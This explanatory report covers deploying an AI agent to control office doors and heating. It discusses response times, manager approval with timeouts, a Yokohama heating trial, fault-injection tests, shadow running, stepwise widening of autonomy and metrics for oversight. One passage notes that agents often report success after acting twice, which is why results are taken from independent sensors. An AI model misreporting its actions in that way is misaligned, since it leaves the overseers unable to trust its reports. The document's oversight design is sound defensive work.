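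The model also takes time to respond. In *ThermoLLM*, Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model choose setpoints for a simulated five-zone office, and each request took 4.1 seconds with extended reasoning switched off. A rival design that first summarised research papers took 6.2 seconds. If the model takes four seconds and the lock takes 3.6, a door with no safeguards would open about 8 seconds after anyone typed something similar, provided the command got through.

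With the safeguards, getting in takes 89 seconds, including 70 seconds waiting for the manager. Better evidence would shorten the delay, but a faster gateway would not noticeably do so. On a working network, a plumber with a booking would get in after about 9 seconds.

Meanwhile, the agent can check the leak sensor and close the third-floor valve, unless that valve also feeds the sprinklers. This limits the damage if Dan is genuine and the door stays locked.

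The network might also fail to deliver the question. If the manager's phone doesn't confirm delivery within ten seconds, the gateway should call it over the mobile network. If the manager hasn't answered within two minutes of the first attempt, the intercom should show an emergency number that it stores locally.

### Changing one setting

Suppose the office gets 100 requests like this, 60 of them genuine. The manager answers a fifth of the questions within 30 seconds and half within two minutes, always correctly. Leaving network faults aside:

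| Setting | Genuine visitors left outside | Strangers let in |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes, silence means no | 30 | 0 |
| 30 seconds, silence means no | 48 | 0 |
| Two minutes, silence means yes | 0 | 20 |

A shorter deadline gives every visitor a decision within 30 seconds, but it leaves 18 more genuine visitors outside. Treating no response as approval eliminates the missed actions but causes 20 mistaken ones. With the values used for the front door, this second change gains 30 and loses 1,980.

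### A trial in a real office

Only the heating column has field evidence, and there is little of it. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 choose the heating settings in a 322 m² office in Yokohama, which had seven heating and cooling units and was used by about 19 people a day. The trial, a project of Mitsubishi Electric and the Matsuo Institute, ran for 38 days in 2024, from January 15 to February 9 and from February 26 to March 8. Neubauer and colleagues give its length as seven and a half weeks, which includes the break between the two periods.

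Every two hours between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., the model received temperatures, weather data, estimated power use and the occupants' comfort ratings, then chose a setting for each unit. The researchers limited it in four ways:

- The prompt gave a permitted range, such as 18 to 26 °C.
- The system ran the model ten times and used the most frequent answer.
- The two-hour interval gave the room time to respond.
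- Operators checked the settings for safety, and people entered them by hand.

Compared with the office's usual automatic mode, fixed at 23 °C, the model cut electricity use by 47.9%, from roughly 82 kilowatt-hours a day to 43. Occupants rated their comfort from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and their ratings were about 26% closer to comfortable. The saving remained in a regression that controlled for outdoor temperature and the number of people present.

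A second version also gave the model a description of a map showing temperatures and where people were. Comfort improved by about the same amount, but the energy saving fell to 35.0%. Sawada and colleagues note that without the map, the model could switch off a unit with people nearby if none of them had sent a rating. Part of the first version's larger saving may therefore have come from switching off units near people. The comfort score wouldn't show this, because it includes only people who sent ratings.

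In the examples Sawada and colleagues describe, the model set units to 19 or 20 °C or switched them off. An ordinary thermostat at 20 °C might have saved much of the same energy, but the trial didn't test one. At least some of the occupants worked for Mitsubishi Electric, which may have affected their ratings.

The trial covered only winter, and few people sent ratings early in the morning. Because people typed in the settings, the trial didn't test lost replies, duplicate commands or conflicts with other software. The results also reflect the combined performance of the model and the operators, because of the operators' check.

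When the researchers ran several models ten times on the same data, the middle half of the answers spanned about 2 °C for some models. Taking the most frequent answer reduces this variation but needs ten model calls. Run one after another at four seconds each, these take 40 seconds, which is fine for a decision made every two hours but too slow for someone waiting at a door. Asking the model to justify its choice from the data needed fewer calls. A single run of Gemini 2.0 then came within 0.5 °C of its own ten-run average more than 90% of the time. This result measures only consistency, so the answers could still be wrong.

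### Injecting faults before launch

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, recommends that operators test first on equipment set aside for tests, then on realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then in live operation. The guidance explicitly covers building management and physical access control.

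On the test equipment, engineers can cause the faults they expect, including lost replies, late commands, crashes and a manager who never answers. The tests should include timeouts where the action happened and timeouts where it didn't, as Li's LIMBO does, because an agent that never resends would cause no duplicates but would never deliver a notice whose first request got lost.

The results should come from an independent record, such as a sensor on the door bolt or a test phone, because agents often report success after sending something twice. Engineers also need proof that each fault occurred. Xu's first 500 trials of lost and delayed replies on each of two computers lacked direct evidence of the fault, so Xu couldn't use them and ran a new set with that evidence.

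Counting duplicates also misses cases where the software can't tell whether an action happened. In one of Xu's configurations, the software kept its keys and records but didn't check the receiving system after a crash. In 100 crashes that came just after the action, it caused no duplicates, but it couldn't tell in any of them whether the action had happened. In an office, this could leave a manager unsure whether a door had unlocked, even if the software never unlocked it twice. With the check, no outcome remained unclear.

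The records can fail too. When Xu made the full system fail to save its evidence, 75 of 100 actions were left unresolved, because the system marks an action as complete only when it has proof. The gateway should probably stop accepting unlock commands for the front door until its log works again, but frost protection should continue regardless.

A fallback also needs to be tested separately. Bhatt and colleagues' controller switches to fixed rules if the model's answer is invalid or the request fails. Invalid answers triggered the fallback in about 0.07% of decisions, or roughly once every two weeks at one decision every 15 minutes. But no request failed during their tests, so the results don't show how well the fallback works during an outage.

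### Running alongside, then acting in steps

The next stage is shadow running. The agent receives live messages and sensor readings and proposes actions, but the gateway records them without carrying them out. The schedule and the manager stay in control. Comparing the agent's proposals with what the schedule and the manager did shows where the agent would have made mistakes and which of the manager's actions it never proposed.

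Shadow running is less informative about heating because the room responds to the schedule, not the agent. If the agent proposes 21 °C and the schedule keeps 19 °C, the room stays cold and the agent may propose more heat. Such repeated proposals look like a runaway loop but might not occur if the agent were in control. Shadow running also can't reveal lost replies to commands, since the gateway sends no commands.

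Rare actions also take too long to test this way. Checking that the agent meets the front door's threshold would take most of a year.

After that, the manager can widen the agent's authority in steps:

1. The agent recommends a change, and the manager makes it.
2. The agent prepares the command, and the manager approves it.
3. The agent changes one heating zone by up to 1 °C during office hours.
4. The agent uses the full heating limits in every office zone.

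Each action should move through the steps separately. A single mode for a whole building, such as Forge Cognition's autonomous mode, would be too coarse if it covered both doors and heating. Heating might reach step 4 after a winter and a summer without serious trouble, while unlocking doors for unlisted visitors stays at step 2 permanently. Neubauer and colleagues would call a tool ready for use only after sustained or repeated operation under human oversight, and they rated the Yokohama trial one level below that.

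The manager also needs rules for reducing the agent's autonomy again. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to control without AI. After one wrong unlock, the manager might again require approval for every door request, while heating could go back a step if people reverse more than 5% of the agent's changes in a week. A new model should start again in shadow mode. Neubauer and colleagues warn that providers can update models without notice, so the contract should require the provider to announce changes.

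### What to measure

Responsiveness is the time from a request to its effect, not to the tool call. The manager should track the median and the slowest 5% separately for each action, because a two-minute wait at the door would barely show in an average over hundreds of quick heating changes. For heating, the manager should record both how long the controller takes to accept the setpoint and how long the room takes to reach it.

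Several other rates matter:

| Rate | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken actions | Actions that people reversed or reported as wrong | Actions taken |
| Repeated actions | Requests that took effect more than once | Requests carried out |
| Missed actions | Wanted actions that never happened or came too late | All wanted actions |
| Unknown outcomes | Commands whose effect nobody could establish | Commands sent |
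| Wrong refusals | Wanted commands that the gateway blocked | Wanted commands |
| Unanswered questions | Questions with no answer by the deadline | Questions asked |
| Fallbacks | Decisions that fixed rules made instead of the model | All decisions |

The log should identify the agent separately from human users, as CISA and its partners recommend. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a person or the agent itself reversed the agent's setting.

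Missed actions are the hardest to count because a log of executed commands doesn't include them. If the agent dismisses "it's freezing in here" as small talk, the log has no entry for it. In Yokohama, such a log would have recorded that a unit switched off as instructed, but not that people were sitting under it.

The gateway therefore has to keep every incoming message, including those that led to no action, along with every refusal and expired command. A person can then check a sample. Suppose the agent takes no action on 1,000 messages a week, and a person checks 100 of them at random and finds three that needed action. The best estimate is 30 missed actions a week, although the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 85.

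The manager can find missed actions, including those that didn't begin with a message, by looking for rooms that stayed outside their temperature range without any command, tenants who asked twice within ten minutes, and people who used the wall thermostat after the agent did nothing. To test the agent, a colleague can send a vague but genuine request once a week, and an engineer can feed the system a false pipe-sensor reading of 3 °C to see whether the heating comes on.
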